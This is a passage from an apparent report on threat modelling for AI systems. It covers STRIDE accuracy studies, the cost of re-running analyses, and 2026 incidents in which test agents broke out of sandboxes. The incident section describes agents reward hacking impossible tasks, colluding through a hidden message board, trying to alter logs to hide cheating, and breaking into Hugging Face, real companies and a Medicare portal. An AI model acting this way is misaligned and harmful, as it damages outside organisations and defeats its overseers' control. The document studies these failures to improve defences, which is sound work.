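A worked example can show that people can carry out a method and that it produces a sensible list of threats. Mauri and Damiani's unsigned labels are good evidence of this kind. But an example cannot show that the method finds more than plain STRIDE would. That would require a second team to analyse the same system with the original table, and none of the works above reports such a comparison.

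The authors also choose the example, and they usually know what it contains. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) claims that its threat model "correctly predicted" indirect prompt injection, which arrives through a document or e-mail, as a critical risk. The chatbot in its example read e-mails from strangers, and the paper cites a 2023 study of this attack, so most security analysts would have made the same prediction without the framework.

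Zambare and colleagues are somewhat more independent because Huang invented MAESTRO, but they still built the agent, chose and scored the threats, and designed the tests. Their results show that the attacks work on their agent, but not that dividing it into layers was useful, since the attacks would have slowed it just as much without that step.

The examples give some evidence about consistency, and it is mostly unfavourable. Bishop Fox, like Zambare and colleagues, moves a problem between layers. Its second version puts an agent with too many permissions in layer 6, and its third puts it in layer 4. If the same authors put a threat in different places within one document, two teams will probably disagree more often. This may do little harm to a single analysis, since the team has found the threat either way. It matters more when a team compares this year's threat model with last year's,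 because some differences will come from how the threats were sorted and not from changes in the system.

The most useful test of a method for systems that change after release would be to have independent analysts apply it to one product, replace the model without telling them what had improved, and see whether their second analysis differed. The closest test so far is the retest of the chatbot, which used the same model with different defences.

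## Studies of how accurately and how often people model threats

If a team repeats its threat analysis after an upgrade and gets a different list of threats, the upgrade may not be the reason, because different people can produce very different lists for the same system. Researchers have measured how many threats people find and miss with STRIDE, and how long they take, mostly in experiments with students. Evidence about practitioners comes mainly from interviews and surveys, which cover how much effort threat models take and how often people return to them.

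### Ten teams and a newspaper system

In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen followed 57 final-year master's students in computer science. In the main part of the study, 41 of them formed ten teams and analysed a system for publishing digital newspapers, whose users include journalists, subscribers and advertisers. Each team drew a data flow diagram of all or part of the system and used STRIDE per element to decide which threat types to consider. It then used 12 of Microsoft's threat trees to find concrete threats, and wrote them up.

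Two of the researchers marked the reports separately and disagreed on fewer than 4% of the 260 threats. On average, a student team reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 incorrect ones, and missed 38.7. Average precision (the share of reported threats that were correct) was 0.81, and average recall (the share of applicable threats that a team found) was 0.36.

Teams found about 1.8 correct threats per hour of work, or 0.9 counting the time they spent writing the threats up. Teams that spent longer did not reliably find more.

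The students also seemed unaware of how much they had missed. They rated the four steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and their final exams confirmed the impression that they were overconfident. The teams that found the search for threats harder tended to find more of them (a correlation of 0.81, though from only ten teams). This casts doubt on Microsoft's old advice to continue until the team feels comfortable with the remaining threats, because the teams with the most left to find may have felt the most comfortable.

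The marking scheme probably makes the students look better than they would on an unfamiliar kind of system. The researchers counted a threat as correct only if it clearly matched an entry in the threat trees, and they counted any applicable entry that a team had not mentioned as a miss. The recall of 0.36 therefore measures the students against a list of known attacks that they had in front of them. A team that thought of a real threat outside the trees would have received no credit for it and would have lost precision. The researchers did not measure how well the students could think of threats that were on no list, such as the refund fraud.

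STRIDE seems to have improved the students' thinking. In the third year of the study, another 16 students in four teams wrote security requirements before and after a STRIDE analysis. Before it, all four teams assumed some kind of login without giving details, although the assignment asked for them. Afterwards they required hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire, and encryption for passwords sent over the network. The improvement may have other causes, because the teams also knew the system better by then and no comparison team did the second round without STRIDE.

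### Different lists for the same system

Three of the ten teams chose the part of the newspaper system that subscribers and advertisers use. They found 15, 38 and 53 correct threats. The team with 53 missed only two, although its diagram was the smallest of all, with seven elements. The other nine teams had an average recall of 0.29.

One team might find 15 threats to the shop's support assistant, and another team might find 38 after the shop has moved to a stronger model. That difference would not by itself show that the new model is more dangerous, because students who analysed the same system differed by at least as much.

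A simple calculation gives an idea of the problem. If each team finds any given threat with probability *r*, independently of the other team, then the share of the second team's correct threats that the first team missed will be about

1 − *r*

At the average recall of 0.36, 64% of the second list of threats would look new even if the system had not changed. That figure is probably too high, because some threats are easier to spot than others and real teams' lists would overlap more. Using the same analysts both times should reduce the differences, but they are also the most likely to repeat their earlier answers.

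The third year of the study came closest to testing a change. The students first added login and permission controls to the newspaper system and then applied STRIDE to the result. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements, compared with 14 in the first two years, and the work took about 74 hours per team instead of 25. Precision (0.76) and recall (0.31) were much as before, but the teams found fewer correct threats per hour, at 0.5. Because only four teams took part, Scandariato and colleagues did not claim statistical significance for these results.

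However, the students were new, so none of them had an old threat model to revise, and the change was structural. No analyst in this study or the later comparisons of STRIDE variants was asked to re-examine a component that had become more capable while its diagram stayed the same. The results give a baseline for such an experiment, but they don't measure how often a team would notice that its assistant had learnt to carry out longer plans.

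### STRIDE per element and STRIDE per interaction

STRIDE has a second common variant, STRIDE per interaction, in which the analyst considers two communicating components together. In a home monitoring system, for example, the analyst might ask what could go wrong when a device sends a command to the central gateway. This approach seems promising for identifying the refund fraud, which depends both on what the assistant requests and on what the refund service fails to check.

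Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested the two variants on 110 students. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison with 45 master's students, who analysed a home monitoring system. The averages per team were:

| Measure | Per element, 2018 | Per interaction, 2018 | Per element, 2022 | Per interaction, 2022 |
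|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Incorrect threats | 14.2 | 15 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

STRIDE per element did slightly better in the first experiment and STRIDE per interaction did slightly better in the second, but neither experiment found a significant difference in precision or in threats per hour. Only recall differed significantly in 2018, and Mbaka and Tuma did not measure it. They tested whether the variants were equivalent, meaning that they differed by no more than 0.5 correct threats an hour or 5% in precision. The test did not show equivalence, and they concluded that the variants were not equivalent. With 22 teams, the safer conclusion is that the question is still open.

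The conditions in 2022 help explain the lower scores, because students worked in pairs instead of groups of about four and had roughly two hours instead of four. One pair listed 63 incorrect threats and seven correct ones. Mbaka and Tuma attribute such totals largely to students naming threat categories without describing the threats, which the study's rules counted as errors. Two other pairs found no correct threats. The change in conditions had a larger effect than the choice of variant, so an organisation that wants better results might gain more by adding people than by switching variants.

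Students are not security professionals, and Mbaka and Tuma mention an earlier study in which 25 practitioners achieved very high accuracy with a different technique. There is less evidence about professionals using STRIDE. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE at two automotive companies. The study had 15 participants, with two teams at each company analysing the same system. The STRIDE teams went through the diagram element by element, while the eSTRIDE teams first analysed which assets mattered and then worked through scenarios.

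Both methods produced the same number of threats in the time available, but the eSTRIDE teams found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect. The study had only four teams, but the result suggests that the order in which analysts work affects whether they reach the serious threats before time runs out. Analysts can also use a scenario to ask what an assistant might do over several steps, although the companies' teams were not analysing AI agents for that purpose.

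### How analysts handle assumptions

Scandariato and colleagues told their students to assume that the newspaper system had no login or permission checks, kept no logs, and used unencrypted connections. Teams could add other assumptions if they documented and justified them, but only two did. One assumed that the database had unlimited storage, which ruled out some denial-of-service threats. The other assumed that the database shared its storage with other systems, which added threats of information disclosure.

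Either assumption would be easy to overlook in a finished report, yet each changed which threats applied. The other eight teams probably also made assumptions beyond the three points they were given, but didn't notice, as most people do when they read 50 pages about an unfamiliar system. Some students also misread the assumptions they had and reported threats to logs that did not exist.

Mbaka and Tuma gave their students a form with an optional column for assumptions, although a missing assumption could count as an error under the marking rules. A team that uses such a form can trace a threat back to the assumption behind it. But all three assumptions about the newspaper system concerned missing defences, and a blank column does not prompt anyone to record what a component cannot do.

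Practitioners interviewed for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) said that reports take a lot of effort for a limited return, and that the process matters more than the document. One feared that teams would stop recording things if threat modelling became a compliance requirement. Another warned that teams assume some other team is dealing with a problem. Valuing the process over the document is reasonable if the main aim is to get developers thinking about security, but it is much less helpful to somebody who opens the threat model a year later to find out which decisions depended on the old language model.

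### What a full revision costs

The best figures on how much time threat modelling takes in industry come from *Threat modeling: from infancy to maturity* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020). The paper reports on 20 projects that Toreon, a Belgian company specialising in threat modelling, carried out for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. Threat-modelling experts spent an average of about 69 hours on each project, with a standard deviation of 32 hours.

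They describe one project in detail, in which everyone already knew the process and the experts needed only 45 hours:

| Phase | Expert hours | Main activities |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | Meeting to agree on scope and goals |
| Modelling | 15 | Drawing the system together, then completing the diagram alone |
| Finding threats | 16 | Session with the customer, then analysis and ranking by an expert |
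| Finishing | 11 | Preparing the review, checking quality, presenting the results |

Finding threats, the part that STRIDE covers, took only about a third of the time. A better table of pairings would therefore do little to shorten a repeat analysis.

When a customer wanted to revise a threat model, repeating the whole process was often the only practical option. Yskout and colleagues say this is partly because the original reasoning gets lost. Participants settle many disagreements and make many assumptions during the sessions, and if nobody links these to the finished model, the next analyst can't safely change one part without redoing most of the rest. Yskout and colleagues recommend documenting the assumptions and the reasons for decisions, especially since the people involved may have changed.

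If a company repeated the full process each time the model in its product changed, the yearly cost in expert time would be:

| Model updates | Full re-runs a year | Hours at the average of 69 | Hours at the example's 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | 69 | 45 |
| Quarterly | 4 | 276 | 180 |
| Monthly | 12 | 828 | 540 |

At an average of 69 hours per update, updating one product's threat model monthly would take one expert about half a working year. A product one standard deviation above the average would need 101 hours per update, or 1,212 hours a year. Ten average products would need 8,280 hours a year, or full-time work for about five people.

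These totals count only the experts' hours. A typical project involved around ten people, including developers, architects and business owners, though not all of them attended every session. In the 45-hour project, the experts spent 21 hours in meetings and joint sessions. If one expert ran them all and five of the customer's staff attended, the staff would have spent another 105 hours. The totals also exclude fixing what the team finds and, for an AI product, testing what the new model can do.

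Multiplying 69 by twelve assumes that the team learns nothing from the previous month. A team that kept good notes could presumably reuse its diagram and skip some meetings when the system's capabilities change. The 20 projects also date from before companies were installing language-model agents, and all came from one consultancy, whose employee Thomas Heyman co-wrote the paper. The figures are a poor guide to the effort a well-organised partial update would take, though they are a reasonable guide when a team has to start again.

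Few companies would pay for twelve full re-runs a year. Williams, Bhat and colleagues, analysts at the consultancy Gartner, say that some teams already skip threat modelling because it takes too long, especially when they have to create a model from scratch. Yskout and colleagues hope that threat models will eventually adapt themselves to the running system, but in 2020 this was the last stage of a research plan.

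### How often teams return to a threat model

Verreydt and colleagues interviewed 13 practitioners at seven large Dutch organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and transport between August 2022 and February 2023. Nearly all agreed that threat modelling should be continuous, with regular reassessments, but in practice it was mostly a one-time activity and teams seldom revisited their models.

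The interviewees gave several reasons for this:

- Security teams had a backlog of high-risk applications that were already running and had never had a threat model.
- Development teams usually decided for themselves when to ask for an analysis, and several interviewees found it hard to identify the right time to start or revisit one.
- Whether anyone acted on the results depended largely on the priorities of the product owner, the person who decides what a team works on next.
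- Existing diagrams were rarely reliable. According to one interviewee, "the documentation we get is almost never up-to-date".

The interviewees liked the idea of software that would prompt a reassessment whenever a change might introduce new threats, but none of their organisations had it. For an AI product, such a tool would have to detect new model checkpoints from the supplier as well as changes in the company's own code.

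Testers, operations staff and the people who respond to security incidents rarely took part in threat modelling, mainly because they had no time. Two interviewees thought that incident responders would be particularly useful. Their help seems even more likely to be useful with an AI agent, since the people who watch a system in daily use may be the first to see it do something its developers did not expect.

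These findings are probably more favourable than the average organisation's experience. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre paid for the research and supplied the contacts, most of the interviewees were advocates of threat modelling, and no organisation in the sample had tried it and given up. The interviewees reported successes, including an early threat model that had helped to prevent a ransomware attack, and said teams were starting to analyse their systems earlier and more regularly. They still found it hard to show that the work was effective, and one called it "an article of faith".

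Surveys cover more organisations in less detail. According to IriusRisk's *2024-2025 State of Threat Modeling Report*, STRIDE is still the most common approach, and most companies combine it with parts of at least three other methods. The report's figure for STRIDE is 88%, which Shostack + Friends Blog's *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025* describes as the share of respondents who selected STRIDE as part of their company's strategy. The survey drew on over 60 organisations, most of which produce between 10 and 100 threat models a year.

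Threat Modeling Connect's *The First-Ever State of Threat Modeling Report is Here* describes the survey as vendor-independent, but IriusRisk, which sells threat-modelling software, backs the practitioners' community that organised it. One commenter on the announcement mentioned 73 complete responses and suspected selection bias, because most participants already followed the community. The 88% figure is therefore good evidence that STRIDE is popular among enthusiasts, but weak evidence about companies in general.

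In the Dutch interviews, Verreydt and colleagues found that teams mostly used STRIDE's six threat categories as a prompt for discussion and did not necessarily follow the table that pairs them with types of system element. The students who missed nearly two thirds of the known threats had applied the method more strictly than many professionals do.

Security Compass' *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025) reports a survey of 130 respondents, mostly in the United States, at companies with at least 500 developers. Among companies that do threat modelling, 45% said they typically did it for every release. The rest did it once a year or only before a product's first release. The share that did it for every release was 60% in financial services and insurance but 11% in the automotive industry.

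Respondents reported that threat modelling took just over 12 days in total, but this average relies on rough conversions. "Days" counted as 3 days and "weeks" as 15, so the answers in weeks, about a tenth of all answers, account for more than half of the total. Security Compass, which commissioned the survey, sells software that automates this work, so it benefits from results that make manual threat modelling look slow and incomplete. The respondents, half of them managers, were also describing how diligent their own companies were, so 45% is probably an overestimate, if anything.

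A "release" normally means a new version of a company's own software, so even companies that analyse every release may miss a supplier's new checkpoint.

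## Incidents in which AI agents acted outside their operators' plans

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organisations' computers. These cases are a way to check whether real failures begin with the assumption that a component's abilities are fixed.

The agents were all running in testing or training environments, not in released products. Developers run one model after another in these environments, and each new model is a competence change, like the new checkpoint in the shop's assistant.

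### The intrusion into Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not intend to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but could fetch software it needed from an internal package service called Artifactory. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says these controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time".

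In May, agents began leaving each other notes in the package service, and some reached the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after it crashed, but agents were on the internet again by 8 July. Some of them inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to their tasks. From 11 to 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, gained administrator rights in parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

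Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used the unsanctioned message board, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task, and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. Not every agent took part. Comments under the paper on the LessWrong forum quote one that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

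STRIDE has a category for each kind of damage:

| Threat | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Used credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users |
| Tampering | Changed a private code repository at Hugging Face |
| Repudiation | Tried to alter logs to hide their cheating |
| Information disclosure | Copied private data and code |
| Denial of service | Overloaded OpenAI's package service until it stopped working on 4 July |
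| Elevation of privilege | Gained administrator rights at OpenAI and at Hugging Face |

(OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use.)

The first notes in May are harder to classify because the agents didn't need to exploit a flaw to leave them. OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for the package service, which let them leave messages there. Like the rogue administrator in the 1999 memo, they used rights they already had for a new purpose.

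OpenAI names both security and alignment causes. The security causes it lists are that agents coordinated unexpectedly, exploited unknown flaws in supporting software and used indirect network paths. The alignment causes it lists are impossible tasks, the models' persistence, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task as intended looked for the answer elsewhere, which researchers call reward hacking.

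The research model had also changed during training, part of which took place while the unintended message board and internet access were available. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs, it found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often and that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. In some cases training had rewarded this behaviour, which made the model more likely to repeat it.

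OpenAI ran the test to find out how good its models were at hacking, but it assumed that the sandbox would hold them whatever the result. In effect, it assumed an upper limit on their skill, as the shop would if it relied on a container to hold its assistant. OpenAI comes close to admitting this when it says that some controls needed strengthening "in light of the capabilities exhibited by the models involved". It now advises other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction or is limited by a human attacker's attention.

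The software around the models also mattered. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions to a model) from its coding product, and found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. These are the company's own results, obtained after it knew what to look for. If they are right, a threat model of the product would have been a poor guide to the same model's behaviour in the test environment.

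### Six of Anthropic's test runs

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into the real systems of an outside organisation. These six runs affected three organisations in total.

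The tests came from the security evaluator Irregular. Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which neither company noticed until the review. Anthropic had believed the machines were offline and told Claude so in the prompt.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional one. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's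 infrastructure. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Under STRIDE, the data theft is information disclosure, the malicious package is tampering, and the use of the security company's credentials is spoofing. In all three incidents Claude also gained rights that nobody had given it, which is elevation of privilege.

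Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It acknowledges that carefully checking the internet connections beforehand would have helped reveal the problem. The mistake would appear on a data flow diagram as a missing arrow from the test machine to the internet. Microsoft's engineers compared the diagram with the running system in 2008, a step meant to catch this kind of mistake. In the attacks, Claude used basic techniques against weak passwords and similar faults, and found no complex vulnerabilities.

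However, a less capable model might have done no damage through the same open connection. To publish its package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an e-mail address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways of paying for a number, failed, and eventually found an e-mail provider that did not ask for one. Anthropic does not say how earlier models behaved with the same connection, so outsiders cannot tell how much this persistence mattered.

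Anthropic also concludes that it must change how it models such threats as AI becomes more capable. The victims here were outside the system, and most had no connection with the test. STRIDE per element encourages analysts to see a test range of fictional companies as low-risk, because they ask what could happen to each part of the system and the range contains nothing worth stealing. An analyst would have to treat the agent as a possible attacker of anyone it could reach. A more capable agent makes that threat worse even if the test range stays the same.

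### The Medicare statistics portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given it questions about medical spending as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government e-mails and text messages released in November, says the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. The agent then made the Medicare website's server carry out its instructions. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file.

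An analyst would classify the agent's control of the server as elevation of privilege, its reading of files as information disclosure and its creation of a file as tampering. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patients' records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics that were not public.

OpenAI was one of two organisations that had made assumptions here. It has not set out its own, but it told ITPro that its models "took actions we did not intend" while looking up answers. It presumably expected an agent with a research question to read what was publicly available. Nobody at OpenAI was likely to notice straight away if the agent did more. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that OpenAI added real-time monitoring of models in training after the incidents.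 OpenAI discovered the breach in August, in a retrospective review of billions of runs, and informed the portal's operator, Services Australia, on 10 September.

Services Australia had relied on the portal to give visitors only published figures. Its security staff confirmed the vulnerability with the help of penetration testers, rated the incident as low in impact, and took the portal offline. The agency then formed a team to deal with coding vulnerabilities in the service. For Services Australia, the agent was an outside attacker, and the flaw seems to have been ordinary. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that it might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its e-mail.

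Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised investigators would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The government carried out a rapid review and in November accepted all 18 of its recommendations, which mostly concern future policy. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the government did not publish the findings. OpenAI's short statements and the released correspondence are therefore the only official public account of the cause.

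### Unknown threat models and unknown incidents

The published accounts do not establish that OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular or Services Australia had a written threat model of the system that failed. OpenAI discusses "threat model implications" and Anthropic how it models threats, but both may mean a general idea of the danger rather than a diagram with a list of threats. An analyst may have predicted the Hugging Face intrusion and been overruled, or nobody may have done the analysis. The incidents can therefore show which assumptions the designs depended on, but not that somebody applied STRIDE properly and it failed.

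The disclosed incidents also don't show how often threat models hold. Anthropic's figures work out at one break-in for about every 23,500 runs reviewed, but four of the six break-ins came from the same test scenario and involved the same coincidence over a name. This is a rate per test run at one company, not a failure rate for threat models. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents, but has not said how many different environments the incidents came from or how many comparable environments had none. Disclosures also leave out the threat models that worked, because those produce no incident to report. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

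Some break-ins have probably gone unnoticed. Hugging Face detected the break-in to its systems, but Services Australia did not detect its own, and neither did the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published. OpenAI is still reviewing its records, but only back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

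The independent check on OpenAI's account was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The web version by Wijk and colleagues gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Neither period includes May, when the agents began leaving each other notes, so the account of how the behaviour started comes from OpenAI alone. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. One commenter on LessWrong still objected that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

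METR wants future investigations to be deeper. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR would like them to answer, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. METR thinks such an investigation could take weeks or months.

### Sorting the causes

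The table sorts the broken assumptions by what a team would have needed to do to discover them in time. The last column is a judgement based on the published facts, since the companies did not sort their causes this way.

| Broken assumption | Incident | Kind of cause | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test machines are offline | Anthropic | Misconfiguration | Checking the connection before the first run |
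| The portal gives visitors only published figures | Medicare | Coding flaw that an ordinary review might catch | A penetration test |
| The package service only delivers software | Hugging Face | Structural change left undrawn | Redrawing the diagram when staff saw the message board in May |
| The sandbox and package service can withstand the agents | Hugging Face | Ability beyond what OpenAI assumed | Testing both against the newest model |
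| A research agent will read only what is public | Medicare | Unclear | Watching the agent during the evaluation |

At OpenAI, the agents made the structural changes themselves, whereas engineers made them in the Fabrikam example. The agents turned a package service into a message board, which created data flows between sandboxes that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. On 26 June they also created administrator accounts for themselves in the service. A team that waits for its own developers to propose a change would have missed these changes.

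The message board could arguably go in the first group instead. The shared credential let agents both read from and write to the package service, so a detailed diagram would have had arrows in both directions from the start. An analyst who considered tampering for that data store could have asked what else the agents might write there, though the question would have seemed pointless for an ordinary program that installs software.

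The notes also increased what the agents could do. On 8 May, an agent tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. By 26 May, others had succeeded, partly by using information agents had exchanged on the board. Further training may have contributed, but some of the new ability was in the contents of a data store, as with the poisoned history file in Zambare and colleagues' network-monitoring agent. Testing one model alone in a clean sandbox would not have revealed that part of the ability.

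The Medicare agent is hard to classify because, as with AISI's simulated attack rates, ability is difficult to separate from inclination. OpenAI may have underestimated the agent's skill, or may have known about it and expected the agent not to use it on a question about statistics.

### The case for plain security errors

Many security professionals would say that none of this required a new theory. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from IANS, an advisory firm for security teams, points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance and to the warning signs that OpenAI missed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes a similar case.

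Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the crash in July, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the package service, but the incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. It also says that security fundamentals, such as giving each component only the access it needs, matter as much as ever.

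This reading fits Anthropic's incidents and the Medicare portal well, and it explains why the trouble at OpenAI lasted two months. If OpenAI had acted on what its staff saw in May, its estimate of the models' ability might not have mattered.

It is less convincing about what happened after OpenAI did act. On 5 and 6 July, the company took the compromised service offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it had found and withdrew the shared credential from new work. It resumed the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents were on the internet again. They later used a separate, previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI had corrected the specific errors but still assumed that a repaired service would contain these models.

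Restarting so soon, with the agents still connected to a shared service, was an error, but it looks like one only to somebody who expects the agents to find another flaw within days. For an ordinary program, repairing the known flaws and resuming work would have been a normal response.

OpenAI now says that it is "not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once". An invariant is a property that should always hold, such as "no agent can reach the internet". OpenAI's explanation is mostly about structural change: people make mistakes, and several unrelated changes over days or weeks can combine to open a gap. It adds that capable agents may exploit such a gap quickly, and recommends that organisations continuously use their own AI agents to try to break each guarantee. Those test agents would improve along with the models, so these tests could also expose a defence that has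 not changed while the agents it contains have become more capable.

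## Methods for re-running a threat model when a system changes

A full re-run takes an expert dozens of hours, so several methods aim to redo only the part of a threat model that a change affects. They differ mainly in the re-run trigger, the event or date that requires a team to reopen its analysis. We can test all of them on two changes to the shop's support assistant. In the structural change, the shop gives the assistant the tool that runs code. In the competence change, the shop moves the assistant to the checkpoint that can find the flaw in the refund service.

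### A check on every piece of work

Tarandach (2025), in *Continuous Threat Modeling*, describes a method that he introduced at the software company Autodesk in 2018. He had worked on it earlier at Dell EMC, where the number and variety of teams ruled out a single process for everyone. His motto is "Threat model every story". A story is a short description of one piece of work, such as a feature that a user wants, and many development teams plan in stories. The method has four steps:

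1. The whole team builds a baseline threat model, using any technique that suits it. Autodesk's handbook suggests subjects to discuss, which according to tl;dr sec include authentication, authorisation and cryptography.
2. The team appoints one or more curators, who maintain the official threat model and a queue of findings.
3. For each story, the developer asks whether it matters for security. If it doesn't, work continues as usual. If it does, the developer either fixes the problem and records it, or labels the story as a candidate finding.
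4. The curators work through the queue and update the threat model.

A new user story therefore triggers the review. Tarandach practises this with trainees on a toy messaging system. One new story lets an administrator change the system's cipher at will, and another lets the police hold copies of the keys to intercept messages. Both obviously need a new look at the threats. A third story only asks for up-to-date documentation, and a developer could probably dismiss it after one question.

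This works well for the code tool, because somebody has to write a story before anyone builds it, and a developer who reads "let the assistant run code" is likely to label the story. The team then examines the new process and its two data flows and leaves the rest of the threat model unchanged.

The new checkpoint is harder to handle. If the supplier switches the model, the shop has no story. But if the shop chooses to upgrade, a developer will get a story such as "move the assistant to the new model", and the result depends on what she asks about it. Autodesk's *Secure Developer Checklist* tells developers to threat-model the third-party components they use by identifying all data flows to and from each one. But the new checkpoint has the same data flows as the old one, so a conscientious developer could follow the instruction and find nothing. The public repository of Autodesk's *Continuous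 Threat Modeling* (2019) last changed in June 2022, before ChatGPT came out, when few developers had components that improved without an edit.

A team could fix part of this by adding a rule that a change of model always matters for security and that someone has to find out what the new model can do. Tarandach would probably not object, since he calls the checklist a starting point and complains that developers treat it as a list of requirements. He also concedes that the resulting threat model won't be perfect, that teams may still need a specialist to teach them, and that poor input gives poor output. Some product teams told him the process was still too heavy. Others asked how they could know they had done everything, a fair question, since the method relies on each developer to notice what matters.

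### Threat models kept as code

A threat model kept as code is a text file that describes the system in a form a program can read. The program draws the diagram and works out the threats, and developers can store the file with the product's source code and see who changed which line. *Automated Threat Analysis and Management in a Continuous Integration Pipeline* (Sion, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2021) argues for running this analysis during the automatic steps that build and test software, because a single analysis at the start soon goes out of date. The Cloud Security Alliance made a similar proposal for AI agents in February 2026, arguing that companies already had agents in production but no threat models for them.

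With the open-source tool pytm, the team describes the system in Python. Pytm comes with more than 100 threats, each with a condition that refers to properties the team has declared. For example, it reports one kind of buffer overflow for a process that reads environment variables and doesn't clean its input or check the input's length. Nine of the threats concern language models, including prompt injection through retrieved content and an agent executing arbitrary code.

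To add the code tool, the shop would insert roughly these lines:

```
runner = Process("Code runner")
code = Dataflow(assistant, runner, "Code to run")
results = Dataflow(runner, assistant, "Results")
assistant.executesCode = True
```

When somebody runs the file again, pytm produces a diagram with the new process and both arrows, and checks every condition against every element. The last line probably adds the threat of arbitrary code execution to the report.

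Threagile, another open-source tool, does much the same from a file called threagile.yaml. According to an OWASP presentation, it checks about 40 rules against the components and the connections between them. In Threagile's example project, the code-hosting service GitHub automatically regenerates the diagram, a PDF report and several data files whenever a developer uploads a changed version of the file. Only a change to this file triggers the re-run, so a developer who adds the code tool to the product but forgets to update the file gets no new analysis.

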